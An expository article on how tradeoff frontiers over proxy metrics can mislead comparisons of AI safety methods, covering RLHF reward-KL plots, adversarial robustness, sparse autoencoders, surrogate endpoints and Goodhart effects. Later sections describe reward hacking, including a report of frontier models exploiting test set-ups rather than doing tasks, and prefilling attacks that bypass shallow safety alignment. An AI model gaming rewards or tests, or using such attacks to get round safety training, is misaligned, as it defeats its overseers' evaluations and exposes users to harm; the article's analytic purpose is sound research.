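# When tradeoff frontiers on proxy metrics mislead comparisons of safety methods

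## What are tradeoff frontiers, and how are they used to compare safety methods?

A tradeoff frontier is a curve showing the best achievable combinations of two measured quantities when getting more of one usually means getting less of the other. Economists and engineers call it a Pareto frontier. Machine learning researchers use these curves to compare methods for making AI systems safer or easier to understand. They pick two quantities, plot a curve for each method, and prefer the method whose curve lies further out.

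Three plots of this kind are common. Developers who train language models on human preferences plot reward, a score for how much people would like a response, against KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Researchers who work on robust image classifiers plot accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, plot the sparsity of a description of a network's internal activity (how few parts it uses) against its fidelity (how much of the activity it captures).

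Most of these quantities are proxy metrics, which people measure because the quantity they care about, called the target, is hard or impossible to measure. For a safety method, the target is usually performance on some downstream task, such as refusing a dangerous request while still answering a similar but harmless one.

### Tracing a curve and comparing two

Most methods have a setting that shifts the balance between the two quantities. To trace a frontier, a researcher trains the system several times with different values of that setting, measures both quantities each time, and plots the results. The researcher then discards any point that another point beats on both axes. The remaining points are an estimate of the method's frontier, because a finite number of training runs can't rule out better results. A method that its inventors tuned for a month will tend to have a better-looking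 estimated frontier than a rival that they ran with default settings.

Let $F_A(k)$ be the best score that method A reaches on one axis when the other axis is at level $k$. Method A has frontier dominance over method B if $F_A(k) \ge F_B(k)$ at every level $k$, and $F_A(k) > F_B(k)$ at some level. This is a strong result because a user can then choose A without first deciding how much of one quantity to give up for the other.

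The curves often cross, in which case neither method dominates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A earns a reward of 4 at a divergence of 5 units and a reward of 5 at 20 units, while B earns 3 and 7 at the same divergences. A is better for a developer who wants to stay close to the original model, and B is better for one who will tolerate a large change. Comparing the areas under the curves doesn't settle such cases, because the areas depend on the range chosen for the plot and a deployed model sits at only one level of divergence.

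Researchers plot curves because a method can score well on one metric by sacrificing the other. An interpretability tool that copies a network's activity exactly is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, and a language model can raise its reward by drifting into text that bears little resemblance to what it used to write. Both would look like progress on a single metric, but plotting the two metrics together shows the loss on the other. Running each method at a range of settings also helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the setting. If method A earned more reward than method B only because its developers penalised divergence less, the two full curves would lie on top of each other.

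### Reward against KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, to their choices. If two responses score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that people prefer the first is roughly $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call this language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses.

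Chasing the score without restraint tends to ruin the model, so the usual objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over many prompts and the responses that the trained policy writes to them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response the policy now writes is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is one nat. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes much of the research in this area as the study of how to use a "KL budget". The setting $\beta$ determines how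 heavily training penalizes divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to gain reward.

Developers can pursue this objective in several ways. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a series of small updates makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws $n$ responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

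For a fixed reward model, this plot has an outer limit that no method can pass. As Lambert derives, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This policy takes the starting model's distribution and tilts it toward high-reward responses, more steeply when $\beta$ is small. Now take any other policy with the same KL divergence as $\pi^*_\beta$. Its penalty is the same, so if its average reward were higher it would beat $\pi^*_\beta$ on the objective, which is impossible. Sweeping $\beta$ in this formula therefore traces the best curve that any training method could reach. Real methods fall short of it, and a method with a better curve falls less short. The plot thus measures how well a method optimises a given reward model. Whether the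 reward model is right is a separate matter, and Lambert notes that even a nearly perfectly trained one is at best correlated with how well the chatbot does in use.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the plot to argue for a change to PPO training. In standard RLHF, the policy gets its score only at the end of a response, so the algorithm has to determine which of perhaps hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes) were responsible for it. The paper's method, Attention Based Credit, spreads the score over the tokens in proportion to the attention each receives in the reward model's last layer. The paper proves that any policy that is optimal under the redistributed reward is also optimal under the original one, so any gain must come from easier optimisation.

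Chan and colleagues plotted average reward against average KL divergence and reported that their method, Attention Based Credit, earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost all values of the divergence. They included the plot because a high reward could come with an unreasonably large divergence. They concluded from it that the method is a better optimisation procedure. The plot also encourages readers to draw a broader conclusion, that the method delivers more of what people asked for with the same amount of change to the model.

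Their curve follows the policy during training, with the same KL target for every method, so it is not quite a frontier in the sense defined above. A sweep would have compared finished policies trained with different values of $\beta$. The curve for standard RLHF bends back because the policy first moves too far from its starting point and then returns. A policy partway through training may not be the best one that standard RLHF could produce at that divergence, so the plot compares the two methods' training paths more than their finished policies.

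Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the reward model is only a proxy for human preference, and they supplemented the curve with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model picks the better of two responses. That model chose their method's response 69% of the time. This result is evidence of helpfulness in single-turn conversation, the behaviour they had trained for, but provides little evidence about safety. They also warned that a method built to optimise the reward better could worsen over-fitting to the reward model. They saw no sign of this in their experiments but had not explored it fully.

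### Accuracy against robustness

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often by changes too small for a person to notice. A threat model is the set of alterations the attacker may make. Most threat models set a limit, written $\epsilon$, on the distance between the original input and the altered one. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a common choice for small images, the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An $L_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

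Adversarial training, the most popular defence, prepares the classifier for the worst alteration within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for an altered image $\tilde{x}$, within distance $\epsilon$ of the real image $x$, that maximizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how wrong the classifier $f_\theta$ is about the true label $y$. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. Training alternates between the two. The resulting classifier usually does somewhat worse on unaltered images than an ordinary one, so researchers report both clean accuracy, on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy, on test images that an attacker may alter by up to $\epsilon$.

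Robust accuracy is hard to measure because when one attack fails to fool the classifier on an image, a better attack might still succeed. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. To address this, researchers often use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four strong attacks, including two that follow the classifier's gradients and one that treats the classifier as a black box.

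Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, objected that a classifier hardened against one threat model often remains vulnerable to others. They replaced the pixel distance in the formula with a perceptual distance, which measures how far apart a neural network's internal activations are for the two images. In their study with human viewers, this distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed the alteration (0.94 when the network was AlexNet, an older image classifier). They called the method perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and tested it against five attacks not used in training: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG-style distortions, spatial warping and recolouring. Their main measure of robustness is the share of test images on which the classifier withstands all five. The table gives their results for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes,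 with accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks alone in the last column.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy against all five attacks (%) | Accuracy against $L_\infty$ alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 55.7 |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 75.3 | 12.3 | 46.1 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 46.8 |
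| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6 | 32.5 | 45.0 |

Laidlaw and colleagues plotted clean accuracy together with accuracy against all five attacks and concluded that at least one PAT classifier on each of their two datasets surpasses the Pareto frontier of adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, for example, PAT with the AlexNet distance has twice the robustness of $L_2$ training and slightly higher clean accuracy. A reader would naturally infer that PAT is the safer choice when nobody knows what an attacker will try, and that its extra robustness need not reduce accuracy.

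For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the claim is weaker. Both PAT classifiers in the main comparison have lower clean accuracy (82.4% and 71.6%) than every adversarially trained classifier they are compared with (84.0% or more), so neither dominates any of those. A variant of PAT from a side experiment, with 85.1% clean accuracy and 8.1% accuracy against all the attacks in that test, beats $L_2$ training, which reached 85.0% and 4.0%. But a classifier trained on the average loss over all the test attacks beats that variant in turn, with 86.8% and 14.7%, though it had the advantage of seeing those attacks in training.

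Dominance is always relative to the two quantities plotted, and here the choice of threat model determines which method dominates. As the last column of the table shows, when the robustness axis covers $L_\infty$ alone instead of all five attacks, $L_\infty$ training beats both PAT classifiers on both axes, even though the classifiers and images are the same.

### Sparsity against fidelity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, an activation vector. Single numbers in that list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. It has two halves:

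$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero. (Here $\sigma$ sets low values to zero and is unrelated to the logistic function above.) Each entry is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error is the squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description.

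Researchers usually care less about the raw error than about what it does to the language model. They replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model carry on from there, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. One common summary is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

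$L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstructions in place, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations (some researchers use the average activation instead). A value of 1 means that the SAE did not increase the loss, and 0 means that it was no better than deleting the activations. Deleting them can increase the loss so much that high values are easy to reach. With invented losses of 2.5 for the intact model, 12.5 with zeros and 2.8 with the SAE, the loss recovered is 97%, although the model has become noticeably worse at predicting text. Other researchers report the plain increase $L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}$. For one model and one layer, the two measures rank SAEs identically because the denominator is fixed.

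In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed a new encoder function, JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold learned in training. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Earlier SAEs set only negative values to zero, so many weak, spurious activations remained. Lowering the encoder's bias removed those but also shrank the genuine ones. The training loss for JumpReLU SAEs is the reconstruction error plus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

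Of the three papers, the one by Rajamanoharan and colleagues comes closest to the textbook procedure. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, and swept $\lambda$ to get a range of sparsity levels. They also trained Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs at a range of sparsity levels, varying $K$, the number of latents the encoder keeps per token, for the TopK SAEs. Then they plotted the increase in loss against L0. At a given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs and consistently beat Gated ones. To check whether this gain had made the latents harder to interpret, they had five people rate a sample of 405 without knowing which design each came from. The ratings were similar for all three designs. The reader can conclude that JumpReLU gives a more faithful picture of the model for the same complexity, without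 making the latents harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called it a mild improvement.

That mild improvement influenced which SAEs many outside researchers would use. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public library of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It uses the JumpReLU design partly because the design was a "slight Pareto improvement" over the alternatives and partly because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Building the library took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 22 million gigabytes of stored activations.

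Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well their interpretability ratings track whatever makes an SAE useful in practice, and they wanted tests on actual tasks, such as controlling a model's behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues reported that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. There is similar uncertainty about the other two plots, because a developer wants a model that behaves well with real users, whatever its reward, and a real attacker may not stay within $\epsilon$. Researchers have since gathered evidence on whether a method with a better curve is also more useful on safety tasks. Some of it concerns DPO, whose inventors published a better reward-KL curve than PPO's, and some comes from SAEBench, a benchmark that tests SAEs on practical tasks.

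## When does winning on two proxies imply winning on the real goal?

A developer who picks the method with the better curve assumes that the target follows the two plotted quantities. We can state in a few lines when that assumption is safe.

Let $u$ be the score on one axis and $k$ the level on the other. In the RLHF plot, $u$ is reward and $k$ is KL divergence. Suppose that the target $T$ depends on these two quantities and nothing else, so that $T = g(u,k)$, and that $g$ rises when either quantity moves in the desired direction. If method A has frontier dominance over method B, then at every level $k$

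$$T_A(k) = g\big(F_A(k),k\big) \;\ge\; g\big(F_B(k),k\big) = T_B(k)$$

This includes the level at which B does best on the target, so if A dominates on the plot, it has a setting at least as good on the target as B's best one. The argument compares the two methods at the same $k$, so it only requires the target to rise with $u$ at a fixed $k$. It holds whether or not a low KL divergence is good in itself.

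Now let the target also depend on a quantity $w$ that is missing from the plot. In the simplest case $T = u - w$, and

$$T_A(k) - T_B(k) = \big[F_A(k) - F_B(k)\big] - \big[w_A(k) - w_B(k)\big]$$

Dominance guarantees that the first bracket is never negative, but it doesn't limit the second. A may still be better if it has slightly more $w$ than B, but B is better if A has much more, and the plot looks the same in both cases. Leaving out $w$ does no harm if the two methods have equal amounts of it at each level, because it then cancels.

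### A worked example

In the invented example below, $w$ is exploitation, the part of the proxy reward that a policy earns from flaws in the reward model rather than from better responses. True reward is proxy reward minus exploitation.

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward, A | Proxy reward, B | Exploitation, A | Exploitation, B | True reward, A | True reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
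| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A has the higher proxy reward everywhere on the plot, and its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 as the divergence increases. On true reward, A wins only at 2 nats, where the two methods have the same amount of exploitation. By 10 nats it is 0.5 behind. A developer who relied on the plot would choose A at 10 nats, the setting with the highest proxy reward in the table and the lowest true reward.

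B's true reward rises with its proxy reward at every step, so a developer who checked the reward model only on B would have concluded that the proxy was sound.

These numbers have two possible explanations. A may have found flaws in the reward model that B hasn't. Or any policy with a proxy reward of 1.8 at 10 nats might have a true reward of 0.6, in which case true reward depends only on the plotted quantities but no longer rises with proxy reward. A developer could investigate by weakening A until its proxy reward at 10 nats fell to 1.4, the same as B's. If A's true reward then differed from B's 1.1, the methods would have to differ in something the plot doesn't show.

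### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians met this problem decades earlier. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to measure something quicker, such as tumour shrinkage or blood pressure. They call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. To make this checkable, he required that

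$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint (such as death) at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $x$ is the treatment. The equation means that patients with the same surrogate history must face the same risk whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also carry some information about the true endpoint.

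If we replace treatments with training methods and the surrogate with the pair of plotted quantities, this is nearly the condition above. Once we know a system's two scores, knowing which method produced it should give us no more information about the target. Reading a frontier also requires the target to rise with the scores, because a developer wants to know which method is better, whereas Prentice wanted a valid test of whether the treatments differ at all.

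The criterion applies only to a particular set of treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which can affect the heart in other ways. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea because the surrogate must have the same relationship to the true endpoint under every treatment compared. By the same reasoning, evidence that reward tracks quality across several variants of PPO does not show that reward tracks quality in a comparison of PPO with DPO.

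Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, collected cases where surrogates had misled doctors. The best-known case involves ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients who had them were almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them effectively. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths among heart-attack survivors, 63 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 on placebo. Fleming and DeMets thought the most important reason for such failures was that a treatment can affect patients through unintended routes that bypass the surrogate. Those routes correspond to $w$ in the equation above.

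### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The clinical criterion describes when a proxy fails but not how optimisation makes it fail. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

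Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the true value plus random error, anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a large error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave a formula for the loss. Let $X$ be the true reward, $Z$ the independent noise and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ the proxy. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed,

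$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. If the true reward has variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings three-quarters of a point of true reward on average. More noise makes the share smaller but never negative, so this kind of noise makes the proxy overstate a gain but can't by itself make the true reward fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward eventually fall in their experiments, and they attributed this mainly to extremal Goodhart.

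Regressional Goodhart alone can be harmless to a comparison. The optimal policy in Lambert's derivation only reweights the starting model's responses according to their proxy reward. If two methods did only this, with the same reward model and normal noise, their average true reward on a given prompt would be the same increasing function of their average proxy reward, so the condition for dominance to carry over would hold. But real training methods also change responses in ways unrelated to reward.

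The result depends on large errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If the noise is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually returns the average true value to what it was without selection, because the most extreme scores are due almost entirely to error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that with some heavy-tailed errors, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

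Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average reward you like at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The policy rarely produces responses with extremely high scores and otherwise behaves like the starting model. If those scores come from errors, it would beat every ordinary method on a reward-KL plot but be only about as useful as the starting model. This may not describe current practice, since scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

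Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation, and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model learns from data in which longer answers are always better, then keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. The method with the higher reward curve has pushed the proxy further, so it may also be more exposed to this problem.

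Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. A policy that learns to write longer answers without adding information raises the reward but not the quality.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this effect in their own experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak to produce it. That assumption is less safe now that METR, which evaluates AI models, has reported on frontier models that exploited the test set-up or visible test cases instead of completing the task (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

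Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against inferring the mechanism from a fall in true reward alone. A fall like A's in the table could have several causes, so they want direct evidence of the mechanism before anyone assigns the fall to a category.

### Four ways the inference breaks

For a comparison of methods, it helps to sort the failures by what is wrong with the plot.

- An axis can mean different things for different methods. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation two algorithms have done. Scores from a judge model can have the same defect. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a judge that recognises 90% of good responses from the old system but only 87% of those from the new one. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then shows up as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing on more prompts only makes the wrong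 answer more precise.

- An unplotted quantity can matter to the target. Exploitation plays this part in the worked example. In a plot of clean accuracy against $L_\infty$ robustness, it can be accuracy against other kinds of attack, as in the results of Laidlaw and colleagues. For sparse autoencoders it can be which information a reconstruction keeps, since two reconstructions with equal error may lose different things.

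- The curve can leave out a baseline or the range that matters. Dominance over B is no help if a simple method that nobody plotted beats both. And a lead between 2 and 10 nats is weak evidence about a model that its developer will train to 30.

- The difference can be within noise. If each proxy reward in the table had a standard error of 0.1, the gap of 0.2 at 2 nats would be only 1.4 standard errors. Researchers often don't check. A review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite covered 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The problem is worse when researchers try twenty variants and publish the best curve, because they have then selected for luck as well as for quality.

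### Testing the link across methods

No experiment can confirm the formal condition, because it requires that no unplotted quantity matters, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers can instead test whether methods that do better on the plot also tend to do better on the target over many comparisons. The strength of that correlation can help a developer decide how much to trust the plot, but even a strong correlation allows exceptions, so it can't guarantee that A beats B in a particular case.

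The correlation has to hold across methods, not just across individual responses. Cancer researchers found an equivalent distinction between patients and trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The surrogate was a complete response, in which drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable invasive cancer. Patients who had a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on how long patients lived without relapse ($R^2$ = 0.03). Another surrogate, disease-free survival after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, did much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 between treatment effects on it and on overall survival.

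One reason for such a gap is that low-risk patients do well on both measures whatever treatment they get. Similarly, a language model's responses to easy prompts may get high proxy and true rewards under any training method. The two rewards would then be well correlated across responses, even if differences between methods on the proxy were unrelated to differences on the true reward.

Schultzberg proved that the two kinds of evidence are independent. Prentice's criterion can hold within every comparison while effects on the proxy give no information about effects on the target across comparisons, and the reverse is also possible. The first case can arise if the relationship between proxy and target reverses from one comparison to the next. The condition at the start of this section avoids that by requiring the same function $g$ for all methods.

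Even a correlation across methods can mislead. Noise in either measurement weakens it. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appears as 0.24, so a weak observed correlation may only mean that the tests were too small. Mixing different families of methods can inflate it. Schultzberg constructed two groups with no correlation within either, and the pooled data had an $R^2$ of 0.81. Someone who combined small tweaks to PPO with different training methods could get a high $R^2$ that was useless for choosing between the tweaks.

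A correlation can also weaken over time. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease progressed once closely predicted its effect on survival, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of 0.46. By then, patients had more effective drugs to take after their cancer progressed, so the first treatment's effect on progression determined less of what happened to them afterwards.

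## Can KL divergence be compared across training methods?

The argument that dominance carries over to the target compares two methods at the same level of one quantity, which on a reward-KL plot is KL divergence. KL divergence is defined the same way whichever method produced the policy, so a developer who measures two policies in the same way can tell which has moved further from the starting model. But equal divergences don't imply that the two methods optimized the reward equally hard or changed equally important behaviour. Researchers can also measure the divergence in several ways, and their choice can shift a curve on the plot.

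### Best-of-n sampling against reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the policy is simply the distribution of the responses it returns. We can work out how far that distribution is from the starting model without running anything. Give each response a rank $u$, the probability that a fresh response from the starting model earns no more reward than it does. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, $u$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is highest near 1. Comparing the two densities gives

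$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n$ = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. For $n$ = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, it is 11.0 − 1.0, or about 10.0 nats. Sixty times as many draws add only about 4 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so one that gave every response a fixed but arbitrary score would produce the same 5.9 nats at $n$ = 1,000.

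This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many researchers have treated it as exact. It is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the $n$ draws. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward for 1. However many draws we take, selection can at most make the output always 1, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. They also found that the formula was loose for a real language model, even at $n$ of about 20, on prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?"

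Published curves that rely on the formula may therefore place best-of-n too far to the right. Correcting this error can only help best-of-n, so it would not reverse a win on such a plot, but it might reverse a narrow loss.

In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO and no KL penalty, and found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is expected if successive updates push in similar directions, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. At that rate, a run that reaches 1 nat after 100 steps reaches 100 nats after 1,000. In best-of-n, going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises the divergence only from 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

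Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to overoptimise it. Because of this result, they warned against using KL to compare optimisation between algorithms, and they gave two reasons. First, some changes to a policy, such as a drift from American to British spelling, increase KL without raising either the reward model's score or the true reward. Second, a very small change can alter behaviour a great deal if it is well targeted.

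For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can't rise by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a small KL divergence allows only a small average gain. At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound, which follows from Pinsker's inequality, to analyse best-of-n. But a policy can also average 0.02 nats by changing by 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others. If those rare prompts are requests for help with a weapon, the average is small even though the policy has changed greatly where it matters most for safety. From 2 nats upwards the bound no longer restricts the gain, and many reward-KL plots extend well beyond that.

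Gao and colleagues suggested the reward model's score as another measure of optimisation, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n both optimise it directly. The two methods looked much more alike on this measure, though not identical. However, a reward-KL plot already uses that score as its other axis.

### Where in a response the divergence lies

A reward-KL plot can put two policies at the same horizontal position even if they have changed in very different ways. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a total of 20 nats could be 0.1 nats on each of 200 tokens or 4 nats on each of 5 tokens. In the simplest case, where the policy always writes the same token at a given point, 0.1 nats means that the starting model gave that token a probability of about 90%, and 4 nats means that it gave it less than 2%. The first policy is slightly more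 likely to write what the starting model would probably have written anyway, while the second has replaced a few words with very different ones, perhaps "Sure, here is how" with a refusal.

The two changes also differ in how easily someone can get around them. In a prefilling attack, anyone running an open model can write the first words of its response and let it continue from there. If the second policy's 5 changed tokens come first, an attacker who writes those tokens bypasses all 20 nats of its change, whereas writing the first policy's first 5 tokens bypasses only 0.5 nats.

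Safety training often resembles the second policy, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At every token of those answers, they measured the KL divergence between a chat model's predictions and those of its base model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

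They then tested how much those tokens matter. Starting the base Llama model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful outputs from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. Starting the chat models' responses with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised their share from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People don't write examples that begin to help and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that training would penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a language model tends to continue in line with what it has already written, and that the gradients at late tokens are small when it does. Training therefore mainly changes the base model's predictions for early tokens, whether the developer uses demonstrations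 or DPO.

These measurements cannot be used to break down the total KL divergence on a published reward-KL plot. That total is an average over responses written by the trained policy, and a chat model almost never writes the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used. Their comparison also includes every difference between a chat model and its base model, including the effects of training for helpfulness.

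Two studies from 2026 measured divergence on a model's own responses, but between the model and a copy of itself with safety instructions in its prompt. They therefore measured the change that the instructions call for, rather than one that training had already made. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this on 500 harmful examples with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The divergence spiked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was also high on words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

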